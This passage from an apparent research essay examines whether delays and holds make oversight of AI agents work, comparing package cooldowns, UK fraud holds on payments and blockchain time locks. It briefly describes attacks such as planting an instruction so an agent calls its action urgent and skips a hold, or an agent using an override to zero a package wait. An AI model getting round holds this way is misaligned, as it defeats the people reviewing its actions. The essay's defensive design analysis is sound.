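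*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) provides the closest direct evidence on how people treat reversible actions. Twenty computer science students used the agent OpenClaw for five everyday tasks and rated each on a scale from 1 to 5. They were happy to give it wide freedom to find a file or plan a schedule. When it had to email a professor, they gave an average rating of 4.65 for wanting it to ask first and 3.10 for trust, the lowest trust rating of the five tasks.

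The importance of the task doesn't seem to explain this drop in trust. Checking which version of an assignment to submit had higher stakes but produced no similar drop. The students could check the agent's answer before acting on it, but a sent email couldn't be taken back. The email was also the only action an outsider would see, so the study can't separate the effect of reversibility from that of embarrassment. It also measured how much control the students wanted, not how carefully they checked anything.

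Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants were more comfortable granting agents limited, low-risk access than allowing destructive actions. How closely they checked an agent depended on the possible consequences, the importance of the task, how much they trusted the agent and how rushed they were. This suggests that some people would check less if they knew they had an undo window, because the consequences would seem milder. But the findings are self-reported, and the study did not test the effect of adding or removing an undo window.

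Older research supports the idea only by analogy. Salerno and colleagues cite studies in which people paid less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly, and long-running research on operators who rely too much or too little on automation. Security warnings resemble permission requests in some ways, but an undo window doesn't interrupt people, so they have no repeated message to get used to. Reliance on automation is a closer parallel, but those operators usually trust a machine to do the job correctly, whereas someone with an undo window trusts that a mistake won't matter.

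No experiment seems to have changed only whether people believe an agent's action is reversible and then counted the mistakes they catch. Researchers could easily test this by having two groups review the same requests and telling only one that it had 48 hours to reverse anything. If both groups caught the same share of mistakes, the worry about reduced care would look exaggerated. If the group told about the 48 hours caught far fewer, designers would have reason to display a reversal period only where reversal really works.

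Until someone runs that experiment, false beliefs about what is covered are the more concrete danger. A Railway customer who had once restored a volume deleted on the dashboard could easily have assumed that the API offered the same protection. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems show more clearly which actions can be undone, which would help people save their attention for the ones that can't.

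### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic interprets its own figures more favourably. Experienced users use automatic approval more but also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that they have moved from checking each step to watching for problems. On this view, people who turn off permission requests are still overseeing the agent.

In interviews by Salerno and colleagues, some practitioners set limits in advance, some followed the agent's work live, and others reviewed the result afterwards. Reviewing afterwards can work well in programming, where people can test code and compare versions before releasing it. A developer who reads only the combined changes from 50 edits may be more careful than one who approves the edits one by one.

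The argument is weaker for long tasks and for actions that leave the computer. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, which many people could watch from start to finish. But the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen attentively for that long. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports that over 80% of long-running turns had little supervision. This figure comes from a vendor and needs independent confirmation, but it fits poorly with the idea that people are watching closely. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not carry over to fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

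A user who watches an agent work also needs time to intervene. Interrupting the agent can stop its next action, but not an email it has already sent. A hold on only the few irreversible actions would suit this kind of supervision well, because the user could let ordinary edits run and still have a minute to stop a payment. The hold would need an alert that stands out from the agent's other activity, and the user would have to be close enough to see it.

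Anthropic could test whether experienced users monitor well by planting a harmless but obvious mistake in the sessions of volunteers who let Claude run freely, and counting how many stop it before it would have taken effect. Recording how long each volunteer took would also measure how quickly people supervising a working agent notice a mistake, which the existing figures don't include.

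## What delays have caught in payments, software packages and blockchains

Programmers, banks and blockchain projects were using delays to guard against mistakes and attacks before anyone supervised AI agents. Nobody designed these delays for agents, so they provide only indirect evidence about agent failures. The evidence is best for software packages, because public records often show when a malicious release appeared and when someone removed it.

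### How a waiting period for packages works

Most programs rely on packages, which are ready-made code that developers download from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Someone who steals a maintainer's login can publish a malicious new version, and automatic update tools may install it in thousands of projects within hours. With a seven-day waiting period, usually called a cooldown, a tool that finds version 2.4 published yesterday installs version 2.3 instead. By the time version 2.4 is old enough to install, the registry may have removed it.

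PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how attackers used an exposed publishing token to upload versions of litellm, a package that connects programs to language models, with added code that stole passwords and keys. PyPI received the first report after 79 minutes and quarantined the release about two and a half hours after the upload. By then, the malicious versions had more than 119,000 downloads. A tool set to wait three days before installing new releases, the setting PyPI uses as its example, would have skipped them. PyPI removed the malicious package from Anthropic's tests after about an hour, so even a one-day wait would probably have protected the 15 systems that ran it.

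### How many attacks a given wait would have avoided

In November 2025, the software engineer William Woodruff examined ten attacks of this kind. *On dependency cooldowns* (2025) quotes him as saying that eight had a window of less than a week and that a 14-day wait would have prevented all but one.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) covers 12 incidents in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases of existing packages. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. A three-day wait would have kept out the same 40, because each was removed within 2.5 days. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

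These results assume that the wait is always enforced. Recent versions of the package manager pnpm skip the default one-day wait if no older release meets the project's version requirements, so some projects with a wait switched on could still have installed a malicious release.

Santos-Grueiro tested a pnpm rule that refuses a release if it has weaker proof of origin than an earlier release of the same package. The rule flagged only 17 of the 41 malicious releases, but these included all five that outlasted the one-day wait, so the two safeguards together would have stopped all 41. That result may not last, because the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding their own proof of origin.

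These samples include only attacks that someone discovered and wrote up, which probably makes delays look more effective than they are. The backdoor in xz, a compression tool used across Linux systems, was found after five weeks, and only because someone noticed a system running slowly. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), an older paper that collected malicious packages, found that they were available for an average of 209 days, and a median of 67, before anyone publicly reported them. Much of the malware on registries consists of new packages with names that resemble popular ones. Fewer people install and examine these packages, and a week's delay does little if nobody looks at one for two months.

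The best length for a delay is unsettled. In a conference talk based on detection times in GitHub's database of security advisories, Tassio (2026) recommends eight days.

### Whether a wait still works if everyone waits

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait rely on others to install the new version first and get hacked. If only victims discovered attacks and everyone waited seven days, the first victims would appear on the eighth day and the wait would achieve nothing. *On dependency cooldowns* argues that Woodruff's figures come from a world where most targets update quickly, so they can't show how attackers would behave if targets updated slowly.

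Defenders of waiting reply that security researchers scan new releases without waiting for victims. PyPI's account gives this some support, since researchers regularly scan its packages and report malware through a priority channel. When attackers also compromised the package telnyx, reports from trusted reporters triggered an automatic quarantine 3 hours and 42 minutes after the upload. However, PyPI doesn't say whether those reporters found the malware by scanning or heard about it from someone who had installed it.

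The litellm attack fits the objection better. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, people discovered it because a bug in the malware crashed a machine that had installed the package. Trend Micro thinks the theft would otherwise have continued unnoticed. PyPI also received 13 reports from concerned users. If everyone had waited before installing, that machine would not have crashed that day, and it's hard to know how much longer a scanner would have taken to find the malware.

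Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns* notes that scanners catch malware only when they have a rule for the signs a particular attacker leaves. An attacker could also write code that does nothing for its first ten days, which would get it through most waits undetected unless someone read the code.

Most projects haven't adopted a delay so far. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update tool. Only 135 adopted its waiting period between July 2025 and April 2026, most commonly setting it to seven days. Dependabot has since made a three-day wait the default, according to *Package managers need to cool down* (2026), so the number of people who install new versions immediately may fall sharply. Researchers could use this change to test the objection.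 If malicious releases of popular packages start to take days to discover instead of hours, victims were doing much of the detecting. If discovery times stay the same, scanners were probably doing much of it.

The Linux distribution Debian partly avoids the problem by sending new uploads first to a version called "unstable". They usually move on to "testing" after two to ten days. People who run "unstable" have chosen to receive uploads first, and everyone else benefits from what they find.

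### When the new version is the repair

A waiting period delays good releases as well as bad ones. If a package's developers announce a security flaw on Monday and publish the repair the same day, a project with a seven-day wait stays vulnerable until the following Monday, and attackers can read the announcement too. *Dependency cooldown considered harmful* argues that a wait mostly delays such repairs and can't catch the attacks that take longest to discover.

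Most tools exempt security fixes from the wait. Dependabot skips it for security updates. Hex, the package manager for the language Elixir, lifts it automatically when the installed version has a known flaw. PyPI recommends pairing a wait with a vulnerability scanner, since otherwise a developer may not know that an urgent fix is available.

Attackers can also exploit exemptions from a delay. *On dependency cooldowns* describes a hypothetical attack in which someone who controls a package publishes a malicious version and then registers a security flaw in the old one, so that update tools install the new version without waiting. The same weakness would affect agents. If a company lets urgent actions skip a hold, an attacker has good reason to plant an instruction that makes the agent call its action urgent.

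### Packages installed by agents

Waiting periods for packages apply to coding agents almost unchanged, because agents install the same packages from the same registries. A wait in Dependabot affects only the updates Dependabot proposes, so an agent that runs an install command itself would bypass it. A wait set in the package manager for the whole machine would cover those commands too, but PyPI's instructions also include a one-line override that sets the wait to zero. If an agent can use that override, the delay isn't enforced.

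A delay can also fail if it is counted from the wrong date. For GitHub Actions, which are reusable steps in automated workflows, Dependabot counts from the date of the underlying code change rather than the release. Code written 100 days ago and released yesterday therefore passes a seven-day wait immediately.

An agent's own actions don't get this kind of public review. Thousands of people can examine a new version of litellm, but only the people a company has chosen can see its agent's request to email a customer list.

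### The UK's hold on suspicious payments

In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money, for example by posing as their builder and giving them new bank details. UK law normally requires the money to reach the recipient's account by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, banks have been able to hold suspicious payments for up to 72 hours beyond that, as HM Treasury explains in its memorandum on the rule.

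If a customer orders a payment on Monday, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to find reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the customer. It can then hold the payment until the end of Friday. The bank can do this only if it needs time to question the customer or a relevant third party, and only for as long as necessary (Regulation Tomorrow, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, 2024). It must also tell the customer about the delay (FIN., *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October*, 2024).

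Because the hold applies only to suspicious payments, it doesn't slow down ordinary ones and leaves bank staff with fewer cases to investigate. But if the bank's initial screening misses a fraud, the payment isn't delayed.

The customer in these cases resembles an agent that has read a planted instruction, because both have the authority to act and believe a false story. A delay alone doesn't correct that belief. If the bank only asks "Did you mean to send this?", the customer will truthfully answer yes, and a fraudster may have rehearsed the bank's call with them.

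The hold is useful if the bank learns something from a source other than the fraudster. It could ring the builder on an old number and hear that the account details never changed, or learn from the recipient's bank that the account opened last week and has already received money from six strangers. A minister said the extra time would help "break the fraudster's spell", according to EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time*. A person may change their mind once they hear from the real builder. With an agent, the reviewer should treat the outside evidence as a reason to cancel the action, without trying to persuade the agent first.

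It isn't clear how much fraud the rule has prevented. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the government's impact assessments, found the one for this rule sufficient but thought the plan for monitoring the rule's effects could be stronger (*The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, 2024). There seems to be no public official count of how many payments banks have held under the rule, or how many of those turned out to be fraudulent. A fall in total fraud wouldn't show how much the rule had prevented, because three weeks before it took effect, the UK also began requiring banks to reimburse most victims, which gave banks a separate reason to stop suspicious payments.

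### Time locks and the attacks that got past them

On a blockchain, a smart contract is a program that can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. Many lending and trading services are made of these programs, and people who own a particular token can vote to change them. A time lock is a public wait, often of about two days, between approving a change and carrying it out. During the wait, anyone can read the change, and users who object can withdraw their money. In some projects, a designated group can also cancel the change, which can otherwise go ahead when the wait ends.

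This is very similar to a hold on an agent's action, because software enforces the wait and the action goes through if nobody objects. Three well-known failures show what else is needed for a delay to work.

Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, lost about $180 million in April 2022. The attacker submitted a malicious proposal and had to wait a day before an emergency vote could pass it. The proposal was public during that day, but the attacker did not yet have enough votes to pass it. In a single transaction, the attacker then borrowed about $1 billion, used it to gain a large majority of the votes, approved the proposal, took the money and repaid the loan. Beanstalk had a delay before the vote but none between approval and execution. A company would make the same mistake if it held an agent's payment plan for a day but let the agent choose the recipient afterwards.

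In May 2023, an attacker changed the code of a proposal at Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, after people had reviewed it. The attacker had presented the proposal as nearly identical to an earlier, harmless one, but it contained a hidden function that let the attacker delete the program and put another at the same address. After voters approved the proposal, the attacker swapped in code that gave them enough votes to control the project. A longer delay would have helped only if somebody had understood the hidden function or checked the code again just before it ran.

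An agent could cause the same problem without a blockchain. If a reviewer approves a request to run a file called "setup", and the agent or an attacker edits that file during the hold, the system will run code the reviewer didn't approve. The system can prevent this by saving a digital fingerprint of the file when the hold begins and refusing to run the file if the fingerprint has changed.

### When the delay holds back the repair

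In September 2021, users of Compound, a lending service, approved an update with a bug that paid some people far too many of Compound's own tokens. No one stopped the update during the public vote or the time lock. Once the payments began, the same process delayed the repair. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said publicly that no administrator could switch the payments off and that any change would take seven days.

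About $80 million in tokens was at risk at first. While the repair was pending, someone triggered an ordinary function that moved tens of millions more into the faulty program. Some recipients returned their tokens, but no one else could intervene.

The lesson for agents is that people should be able to stop an agent without the delay that applies to changing it. Suppose an agent starts sending wrong refunds, and every change to its settings must wait one hour. The person who notices should be able to pause the refunds at once, even if the corrected settings still have to wait. A pause can also do harm, but it is usually easier to reverse than a payment.

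### A proposal stopped after the vote

In another Compound case, the wait seems to have helped. In July 2024, a group of token holders narrowly won a vote to move about $24 million of the project's tokens into an investment product the group had set up. Opponents called it an attack on the treasury, while the group said it had followed the rules. The time lock delayed the transfer, and before it could take effect, the two sides negotiated and the group cancelled the proposal in return for work on a different product.

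Without the time lock, the tokens could have moved as soon as the vote ended, and the opponents would have had much less to bargain with. The delay gave them time to get the proposal stopped, but it didn't help anyone discover the problem, because they had already noticed the proposal and campaigned against it. It is also uncertain whether the project would have lost the money, since that depends on what the group would have done with it.

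### Independent people with a way to object

In all three fields, the useful part of a delay is what other people can learn and do before it ends.

| Delay | Who can look | What they can find out | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period for packages | Researchers, registry staff and early users | What the code does | Report it, so that the registry removes it for everyone |
| UK payment hold | The customer's bank, with help from third parties | Whether the recipient and the story are genuine | Refuse the payment |
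| Blockchain time lock | Anyone who can read the code | What the change will do, if nobody can alter it later | Withdraw money, or cancel the change where the project allows it |

Delays have by far the best record in software packages, where conditions are also the most favourable. Many people have a reason to check a release, they don't rely on its publisher's description, and a registry can act on a report within hours. At Compound in 2021, many people saw the harm but had no way to stop it. At Tornado Cash, people could vote but relied on a misleading description.

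A company that holds an agent's actions usually has none of these outsiders at first, but it can bring some in, for example by sending the details of a new payment to the supplier's known contact or showing a planned database deletion to the team that uses the database. These people haven't read the planted instruction and don't share the agent's mistaken assumption, but they need a way to cancel the action before the hold expires.
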